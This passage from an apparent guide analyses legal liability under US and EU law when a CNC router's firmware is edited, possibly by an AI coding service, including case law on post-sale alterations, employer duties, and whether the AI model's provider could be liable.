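A separate standard, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and setup where an unexpected start could injure someone. Workers must disconnect the machine from its energy source and lock the disconnecting device. Push buttons and other parts of the control circuit do not count, so a stop button that the firmware reads cannot satisfy the rule. For a small router with a plug, unplugging the machine is enough if the person working on it keeps exclusive control of the plug.

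In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many states started from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law. Under that section, a seller is liable for a dangerous defect if the product reaches the user "without substantial change". Courts differ on how far a later alteration protects the manufacturer, especially if the manufacturer could have foreseen it.

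Two New York cases concern a manufacturer's liability for a machine altered after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its production, and a worker's hand was injured inside the machine. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for an injury caused by a substantial alteration after the sale. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost his hand and part of his forearm. The same court held that a manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of a foreseeable alteration.

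Firmware edited to ignore a door switch is like the hole in the safety gate, but much harder to see. A manufacturer that advertises easy customisation would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the edit.

### The same edit in three settings

Suppose the AI-written dust extractor edit from the earlier example restarts a job while someone is clearing the hose, and the cutter injures their hand.

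In the EU, a hobbyist working alone at home who asked for this edit on a bought router is not its manufacturer and has broken none of a manufacturer's duties. But that exemption does not entitle the owner to compensation for the injury. A claim against the router's maker would need a defect that the edit did not cause, such as an emergency stop that failed to cut the power, and the owner's fault could reduce the compensation. In the US, the maker would cite the alteration in its defense. Copies of the old and new firmware could be the deciding evidence in either dispute, which is another reason to save them.

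If the injured person is a visitor, ordinary negligence law applies, and a court would ask whether the owner took reasonable care. Being unable to read the code would probably not help the owner, because the owner could still have tested the restart with no cutter fitted or kept the visitor away.

A small workshop with employees cannot use the EU exemption for private owners. If the edit counts as a substantial modification, the business has to assess the machine again before anyone uses it. Even if it does not, national laws based on Directive 2009/104/EC require employers to keep work equipment safe throughout its working life. In the US, the employer could face a penalty for poor guarding or for the lack of a lockout procedure. These duties are the same whether the owner, an employee or an agent made the change.

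In the US, the injured employee would usually receive workers' compensation without proving fault, but in most cases could not also sue the employer for negligence. Any lawsuit would therefore probably be against the router's manufacturer, whose main defence would be that the employer had edited the firmware.

In the EU, a company that sells routers with the edited firmware under its own name is their manufacturer. It must assess the risks before the sale, including those of software updates it already foresees. Under the EU's recitals, manufacturers should also take account of consumers' lack of experience if consumers may use the machine. It is easy to foresee someone reaching towards a paused router, so the assessment should cover the restart.

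The seller's liability for a defect does not depend on whether anyone at the company could read the code. Strict product liability in the US is similar, because it depends on whether the machine was defective when the company sold it. A company that ships 50 such routers also ships the same fault in all 50. It needs a qualified person to answer for the firmware, even if a model wrote all of it.

### The position of the model's provider

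It is unsettled whether the injured person could also claim against the company that supplies the model. The recitals of the Product Liability Directive treat AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers, but they exclude information, which includes the mere source code of software. The C code that a coding service returns may therefore not be a product, even though the service itself is one.

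Courts still have to decide whether a dangerous edit is a defect in the service or only bad information. The case for holding the provider liable looks stronger when an agent compiles the edit, flashes it and starts the cut than when a chatbot gives the owner code to copy. Even then, the provider could argue that the request was vague, that the owner approved the change, or that the machine should have had an independent stop. A separate EU proposal on AI liability will not settle the question, because the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

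EUROGIP explains that an EU regulation that took effect in July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, with a deadline of 2 August 2028. These requirements cover AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people. They would not apply to a model that only wrote the firmware and has no part in running the machine, but they might apply to a camera check like the one in GCode Sentinel if it protects people.

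Providers' standard terms place much of the risk on the customer. In its December 2024 terms for US consumers, OpenAI supplied its service "as is" and told users to check the output. It capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. Google's general terms for developers have prohibited uses in which a failure could lead to death or injury, such as nuclear facilities and life support. A CNC router can injure someone, but it is very different from those examples, so it is unclear whether the ban covers it.

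A visitor injured by the router never agreed to these terms, so a liability cap would not normally bind the visitor. A cap also cannot remove a provider's liability to an injured person under the EU Directive, if a court finds that the Directive applies. Providers revise their terms often, so a business should read the current version before it lets an agent change or run a machine.
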